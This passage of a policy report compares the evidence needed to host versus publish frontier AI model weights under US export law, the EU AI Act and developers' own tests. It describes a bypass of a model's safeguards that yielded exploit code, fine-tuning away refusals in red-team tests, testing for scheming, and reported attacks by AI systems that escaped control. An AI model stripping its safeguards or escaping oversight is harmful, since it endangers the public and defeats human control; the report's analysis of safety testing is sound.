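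A developer with a model above the threshold might therefore have needed a licence to install the weights in a customer's data centre abroad, but could have published them for anyone, including that customer, without one. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that the rule did not control weights freely available to the public.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, explains that published weights fall outside export controls because nobody can contain their distribution. This is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but a poor one for leaving the decision to publish uncontrolled, since that is the last point at which a control could work. A better reason is NTIA's finding, six months earlier, that there was not enough evidence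 to justify restricting open weights.

The control on weights would also have had little effect on ordinary hosted services. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the weights of a model offered through an API never leave the developer's servers. The rule was aimed at private transfers of weights, and neither open-weight release nor hosted deployment usually involves one. It was designed mainly to control who received the weights and how well recipients protected them, not to establish whether a model was safe to release.

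### How an open release could free a closed model

The threshold of 10^26 could rise. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not control a closed model if its training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model, and P the number used to train the most advanced published one, the control applied only when

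C > 10^26 and C ≥ P

Suppose three companies hold closed models, and the most advanced published model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. All three closed models are subject to export controls. Then a fourth company publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
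| B | 4 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| C | 9 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

The owners of A and B can now send their weights abroad without a licence under this category, although they have not changed or retested their models. The fourth company could presumably be Chinese, since ArentFox Schiff describes the exclusion as depending on whether a model is published, not on who published it.

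This is a form of the marginal-risk argument. If a foreign government can download a model as good as B, keeping B from it achieves little. But the rule compared models by the computing power used to train them, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. B would be exempt even if better data or training methods had made it much better than the published model at finding software flaws. The exclusion could also have given companies a reason to publish, since the owner of C could have exempted C by releasing one model trained with slightly more than 9 × 10^26 operations.

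Companies could ask BIS to classify their models or do it themselves, using BIS guidance and technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. ArentFox Schiff thought companies might find it very difficult to compare a closed model with the published ones.

The rule gave companies 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Some commentators call category 4E091 rescinded, while Reddie calls it unenforced. Either way, the government had no working control on weights when it became worried about a particular model a year later.

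### The action against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes it as covering "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person", wherever they were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time,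 it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce had often used such letters to block chip sales to China.

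According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. A Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The regulation fits the order badly because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

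A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. According to the Harvard essay, BIS decided in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce could reply that access lets users copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. People can sometimes, with great effort, work out a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as a deemed export.

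Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use regulated cyberattack tools. But this would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if the law clearly covered it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

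#### The evidence

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

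Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described something much smaller. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later reported that the researchers had used Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

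Anthropic's comparison addresses the right question, which is whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not already get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Commerce did not publish a comparison of its own. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted, had the same capability (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

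If they did, the order mainly took a tool away from Anthropic's customers. If Fable's safeguards had instead hidden a much greater ability that the bypass could expose, shutting Fable down quickly would have made sense. Officials may have had classified evidence of this, but outsiders had no way to judge.

#### How it ended

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos without a licence but kept the restrictions on Fable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline.

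By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

According to a Reuters report cited by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to three conditions: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Separately, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced future models and their safeguards, so they could test both before broad release.

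An order issued after release led to more testing before later releases, but only through one company's promises. Commerce had still not stated what evidence is required for a model to stay available. Anthropic and several partners have started drafting a way to score how serious a bypass is. One of their four criteria is how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. This criterion applies the idea of marginal risk to a hosted service.

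### If the weights had been public

If Anthropic had published the weights of the model behind Fable on 9 June, an order three days later would have come too late, because other people would already have had copies. They also would not have needed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, because Anthropic's filters would not have applied to those copies.

The legal position would have changed as well:

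| State of the model | Do the export regulations cover it? | What an order could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, weights secret | The weights, yes; ordinary use, disputed | End access within hours |
| Weights secret, open release planned | Probably, until publication | Perhaps block the release |
| Weights posted for anyone to copy | No, under the current rule | Very little |

The Harvard essay suggests that even the hosted Fable might have escaped control as widely disseminated software. This defence seems weak because, although Anthropic had given very wide access to the model, customers received only its answers, and nobody outside the company could copy it. A developer that had published its model's weights would have a much stronger claim.

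The middle row is the least certain. Weights are not published until the developer posts them, so a letter sent the day before might bring the upload under a licence requirement. The developer could answer that export law exempts published technology so that people can publish without permission, and would probably raise the First Amendment too. No such letter appears to have tested the question.

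A new exception to § 734.7, like the one for gun files, would give the government a stronger legal basis for acting before an open release. It could also bar Americans from continuing to distribute a dangerous model that is already public, but the government could not recall existing copies. To use export law to block a release, officials would need evidence about the model beforehand. Under the present rules, they can wait until a hosted model causes concern, because they can still shut it down.

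### Chinese open models and control of use

American export law fits foreign models even less well. When a laboratory in Hangzhou posts its own weights, it is not exporting anything from the United States in the ordinary sense, so Washington would have to control the model's import or use to keep it out. Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models have circulated in the United States since July 2026, partly on the grounds that their developers copied the outputs of American models. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' capabilities by querying them systematically.

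One possible basis for a ban is Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The Harvard essay describes the order as designed for imports, which made it a poor tool against Anthropic but would make it a better one against a Chinese model. The order rests on an emergency-powers statute that does not allow controls on "informational materials", and users of a banned model could argue that published weights qualify.

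A ban of this kind would not require developers to produce evidence about a model's risks before release. The proof of copying would come from an American host's usage records, such as millions of systematic queries from linked accounts, and these are weak evidence of whether the resulting model can help someone build a weapon. A laboratory could publish a dangerous model without breaking the rule if it had copied nobody, while one that had copied extensively could lose access to American customers even if an adversarial fine-tuning test of its model found nothing alarming.

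A ban on use in the United States would not stop the laboratory from publishing either. American companies would probably comply, but criminals and users in other countries could still download the weights. The ban would become an evidence requirement only if the government allowed foreign models once they had passed specified safety tests. Even then, a developer that did not care about the American market could skip the tests and publish.

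## The EU rules in application, 2025–2026

The EU requires safety testing before the most capable AI models can be supplied to its market, wherever the developer is based. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Commission guidelines and a voluntary Code of Practice, both from July 2025, explain who has to comply and how. The Act sets the same duties for hosted and open-weight models in the systemic-risk class, but a developer that follows the Code usually needs stronger evidence to publish a model's weights than to host it.

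### Which licences count as open source

The Act exempts developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class from some documentation requirements and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licences qualify. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

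A qualifying licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. The Commission gives four examples of terms that forfeit the exemption:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on redistributing the model or its components;
- a requirement to get another licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for specific uses.

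In each case the developer uses its intellectual property to keep some people from using or sharing the model, whereas the Commission sees open-source licensing as using copyright to spread a model widely. The Act also justifies the exemption partly by the research and economic growth that open models enable, and a model closed to commercial users contributes less to both.

A licence may require credit and require modified versions to carry comparable terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. A developer can verify users' identities before they download the model, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

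The developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. The Commission considers a model monetised if companies must pay for it while academics do not, if users must buy support to get it, or if it is available only on the developer's own site and that site charges or carries paid advertisements. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data only for security. Optional extras do not count, so a developer can give away the weights and still sell technical support or a premium version.

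The licences of two models show how the test works. Both models appear to be below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, so the exemption is relevant. The compute estimates use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token and, for Kimi K2, count only the 32 billion parameters used for each token.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training operations | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
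| Licence term for large users | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Open source under the guidelines? | No | Probably |

Meta's license term nearly matches the Commission's example of a forbidden user cap. Moonshot's term also depends on scale, but it only requires credit, which the Commission allows. Moonshot is therefore probably exempt from the technical documentation that Meta has to prepare, although neither term affects how dangerous the model is. Both models came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

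### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but the Act does not specify when doing so makes them subject to a provider's duties. The Commission considers them a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

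Suppose a developer trained a systemic-risk model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model, and must notify the Commission, if the modification takes more than 10^25 operations, a third of the original amount. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the cutoff is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

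Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation. For $50, someone might rent a data-centre chip for 20 hours. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the chip would perform about 3 × 10^19 operations. The company in the example would need roughly 350,000 times as many to become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

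The original developer therefore remains the only provider in the cases that worry people most. The Commission moves the duties after a very large modification because, it says, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the modification will change the risk. By the same reasoning, a developer can foresee fine-tuning that uses little compute and should account for it before publishing the weights.

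When a customer fine-tunes a model through a host's API, the host keeps the weights. The Commission considers control over the weights a potentially important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the host may remain responsible even for a large modification.

The guidelines are more lenient toward distillation. A developer that trains a small model on a larger one's output does not have to count the computing power used to train the larger model, but does have to count the operations used to generate training data that is not public. A distilled open-weight model could therefore come close to the larger model's abilities while staying below 10^25 operations, and so avoid the automatic presumption of systemic risk.

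### How the Code of Practice treats open weights

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to developers of systemic-risk models. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define measurable capability levels and explain which levels they consider acceptable, and with what safeguards. They may release a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

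The table lists the provisions where deployment mode makes a difference or might be expected to.

| Subject | What the Code requires | Demand on an open-weight model, compared with a hosted one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Consider the release strategy and how easily others could remove the guardrails | More |
| Capability tests | Match the skills and methods of the people likely to misuse the model | More |
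| Safeguards | Make them robust enough for the chosen release strategy, including against fine-tuning attacks | More |
| Safety margin | Allow for people getting round or disabling the safeguards | Same text, more in practice |
| Outside evaluation before release | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | Same |
| Comparison with a model already judged safe | Show that there is no material increase in risk | More, if the earlier model was hosted |
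| Monitoring after release | Gather information on use and give outside evaluators free access | Less |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents and their causes | Same text, harder to meet |
| Weight security | Protect the weights until publication or secure deletion | Less |

#### Fine-tuning

The rule on capability tests nearly requires an adversarial fine-tuning test for open weights. Evaluators must get at least as much capability out of the model as the misusers in each risk scenario could. If the scenario involves a criminal group with the weights and a few thousand dollars, testers who only prompt the model do not meet that standard.

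Hosts also have to account for fine-tuning, which the Code lists as a way to bring out any model's full capabilities. Every signatory has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out those capabilities. But only a host may then rely on filters and account checks to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A publisher of open weights has to show either that the risk is acceptable without safeguards or that the safeguards in the weights survive fine-tuning.

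#### Models already judged safe

A signatory has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it can skip outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its safety report. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference, including in safeguards, that would foreseeably make it materially riskier. A developer that has safely hosted a model would therefore struggle to use it as the reference for an equally capable open-weight one.

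This comparison resembles a marginal-risk test, but with a stricter baseline than NTIA's. A model qualifies as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or if its developer has completed the Code's risk assessment and sent the AI Office a report. There must also be no reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable. A signatory needs detailed information about the reference model, including the weights if another company made it. A signatory therefore could not cite a powerful model that a non-signatory released after the Code's publication without such a report, even if anyone can download it.

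#### Security and monitoring

The baseline for weight security is much looser. A signatory does not have to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, even if no one has judged that downloadable model safe. One company's open release can therefore free other companies from protecting their weaker closed models, much as it could have freed them from export controls under the American AI Diffusion rule, although the Code compares models by capability rather than by computing power, as the American rule did.

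Monitoring after release is lighter for a company that only publishes weights, mainly because it can observe less. A signatory must include its own products in its monitoring, but such a company may not have any. It could instead search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. Publishing the weights can count as giving outside evaluators access, but the evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may not have published.

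### Before hosting and before publishing

Suppose a signatory is training a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. Under its own safety framework, a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is acceptable only if safeguards reliably block such help. In tests, the company's filters stop nearly all requests for it. The model gives the help once evaluators remove the filters and fine-tune away its refusals.

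Up to this point the procedure is the same for both kinds of release:

1. The company notifies the Commission, normally before the main training run starts.
2. It finalises its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release.
3. Its own staff and independent evaluators test the model. The Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. If a serious search turns up no qualified outsider, the company may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.
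4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office.

The difference lies in what the company has to show at the fourth step:

| Question | Before hosting | Before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What could misusers get out of the model? | What they could get through the service, or by stealing the weights | What they could get by fine-tuning their own copy |
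| Which safeguards count? | Filters, refusals, account checks and usage monitoring | Only those that still work on a downloaded copy |
| How wide must the safety margin be? | Wide enough to cover the time until the company can patch or withdraw the model | Wide enough to cover better fine-tuning methods and tools for as long as people use the model |
| Are the weights secure? | The company must protect them for as long as it hosts the model | The company must protect them until publication |

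The company can host the model if its filters withstand serious attempts to bypass them and its security is adequate. It cannot publish the weights without breaking its own framework. It could retrain the model without the dangerous biology data and test it again. It could also offer the model only as a service at first, since the Code lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safeguard.

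Another signatory might publish the same model, because each company defines its own acceptable risk. The Code requires the company to justify that choice in detail, but not to get the AI Office's approval. The company must normally submit its report by the day of release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 working days later, as long as the company promptly sends an interim version with its justification. If officials then found a mistake in the test results, they could still require changes to a hosted service, but thousands of people could have downloaded a popular open model during those three weeks.

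The Code goes further than the Act when a company hosts a model in January and publishes its weights in June. Signatories must update their report when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as a change in how people can use the model. If the update results from a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a full new assessment before making that change available. These duties can apply even if the weights stay the same, because the Code treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of a model. If the January report relied on filters, its reasoning would no longer hold in June.

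### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories at the start of August 2026. They include Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as companies that have published the weights of some of their models, such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it was concerned that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list of signatories either, so some of the most important publishers of open weights have not accepted the Code's stricter evidence requirements.

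Companies that have not signed the Code still have to comply with the Act. They must show the AI Office how they meet their duties by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It is unclear whether the Act itself requires them to run an adversarial fine-tuning test before open release, since the guidelines do not mention one either.

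### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shortly before these powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

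The Digital Omnibus did not change the duties for systemic-risk models. Its longest delay, to August 2028, applies to high-risk systems built into regulated products, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Its ban on systems that generate abusive sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and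 how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

By October the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

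There appears to have been no public enforcement action over an open-weight model or against a Chinese developer by early December 2026. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the August requests, so some of them may publish weights. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The Act requires open-source developers to publish that summary too.

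The early focus on closed models is understandable, because the publicised incidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic, and questions about theft make little sense once a model's weights are public. Another reason is that models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4, do not have to comply until August 2027.

In November a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to check developers' own statements, such as those about computing power and test results. Test results are easier to check for an open-weight model, because officials can download it and run the tests without asking for access. Removing an open-weight model from the market is much harder, because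 an order to take down the files would not affect copies already downloaded.

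## What developers tested before opening weights, 2019–2026

In 2019, when no law required developers to test language models, OpenAI took nine months to publish one in full because it was worried about misuse. Before publishing a model's weights, some developers now try to find out how dangerous other people could make it. But each developer still largely chooses its own tests and decides what result would stop a release.

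### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the largest version to write spam, abuse and fake news, so it published the smallest version first and the others in steps:

| Month in 2019 | Version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million parameters |
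| August | 774 million parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters |

Between the staged releases of GPT-2, OpenAI looked for signs that people were misusing the published versions, and shared larger ones privately with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text written by GPT-2. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest, so the last step raised credibility only slightly. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, which the company did not consider accurate enough to rely on alone.

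When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Withholding the model would have achieved little by then, because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica in August.

The lack of evidence was less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had no usage logs for the published versions and how people use a small model is a poor guide to how they would use a large one. Each step was also irreversible. Staged release works better if the developer first hosts the same model that it plans to publish.

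### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Reports on earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how readily the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI considered this approach flawed because it tests only the released version and not what an attacker could turn it into. It therefore studied how gpt-oss compared with existing models and how much more capable an attacker could make it.

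The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as good as they could make it at biology, where it could use a web browser, and separately at hacking exercises. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

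#### Biology

The main comparison was with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how for making biological threats | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
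| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

On questions requiring long answers, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. A test of refusals alone would have missed this capability. The fine-tuned model still scored below the expert score of 54% at finding errors in procedures.

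SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, two of the models that mattered most for judging marginal risk, because both came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also gave feedback on the study.

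OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. This seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general abilities for which OpenAI had not made this cut. The result does not necessarily contradict UK AISI's finding that leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences later, because halving a dataset is not the same as removing the dangerous documents from it, and most of the tests measured ordinary laboratory knowledge.

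#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and tested it on professional-level ones they had set aside. It scored slightly higher than it had before the training, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. They also tested the models on five simulated networks, where no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

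Removing refusals did not improve the model's performance, because the original model had never refused a task in these tests. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

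#### The decision to publish

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do with open models in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The argument depends partly on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so it was presumably below that level too.

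OpenAI's method probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because the company did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, though an attacker could do both. However, the researchers warned against relying on marginal comparisons alone, since a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one making a clear difference.

#### Later tools and later fine-tuning

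The study estimates what skilled people could do with gpt-oss in mid-2025. The tools used with the model can improve even though its weights stay the same. The researchers used simple software for browsing and running commands, and their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They acknowledged that the model might perform better with better software or with further training on the documents they had filtered out.

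The cybersecurity result may not last. If the model fails because it misjudges time limits and handles tools badly, better agent software could help with both. An attacker in 2027 could also use a newer model to write training examples for gpt-oss. OpenAI could repeat its test then, but a bad result would come too late to affect the release. A developer that relies on this kind of test therefore needs a wide safety margin.

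### Thinking Machines and the stages before open release

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous capabilities easier to use.

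Its own staff tested the model on dangerous knowledge, on general misuse, and on harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI tested for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested for harm to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tested for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
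- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

According to Thinking Machines, none of the testers found that Inkling meaningfully increased real-world risk over existing open models, and none of those who examined its safeguards found them meaningfully weaker. The company also trained versions of Inkling that complied with harmful requests, and these gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks.

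This adversarial fine-tuning appears to have been less ambitious than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the model to comply, but not to get better at biology or hacking. OpenAI found that most of its gains in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so a test without a similar tool could miss some of the danger. Thinking Machines also gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how close Inkling came to a worrying result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found Inkling's model card, the developer's description of the model and its tests, much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

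A low marginal risk may not be enough in the EU. Willison reports that Inkling uses 41 billion parameters at a time and that its training data came to 45 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

This is just above the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Inkling has a standard open-source licence, but such a licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model from the Act's safety duties.

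#### The proposed stages

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages:

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Use the hosted model | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the hosted model | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the model's internals | Study how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
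| The public | Use the hosted model under monitoring | Show how people try to misuse it |
| Anyone | Download the weights | Run and change the model freely |

At each stage, the company wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it does not treat the stages as a fixed sequence that must end with publication. The stages are also meant to give defenders time to prepare, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable later without any change to the model.

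Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. The stages must also move quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model. Someone planning a serious attack has a good reason to wait for the weights, so seeing little misuse during the monitored, hosted stage is only modest evidence about what will happen after publication.

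Inkling did not go through most of these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that its weights were available at launch, alongside a hosted fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Publishing Inkling at once is consistent with the proposal if similar models were already public, but the release then provides little evidence about whether the stages would work for a frontier model. The company has not yet decided how to measure defenders' readiness or what new capability should halt the process.

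### What company frameworks ask of an open release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for open release. DeepSeek's policy explicitly sets a stricter standard for publishing weights than for hosting. Other companies use the same risk levels for both, but applying those levels can still be stricter on open weights.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as having reached the High level in biology, but still offered it to users with safeguards. OpenAI expected that if open models reached that level, it would probably need new methods to keep releasing them safely, such as ways to prevent people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. The same threshold applies to hosted and open models, but developers can use safeguards on a hosted model above it that are not yet available for open weights.

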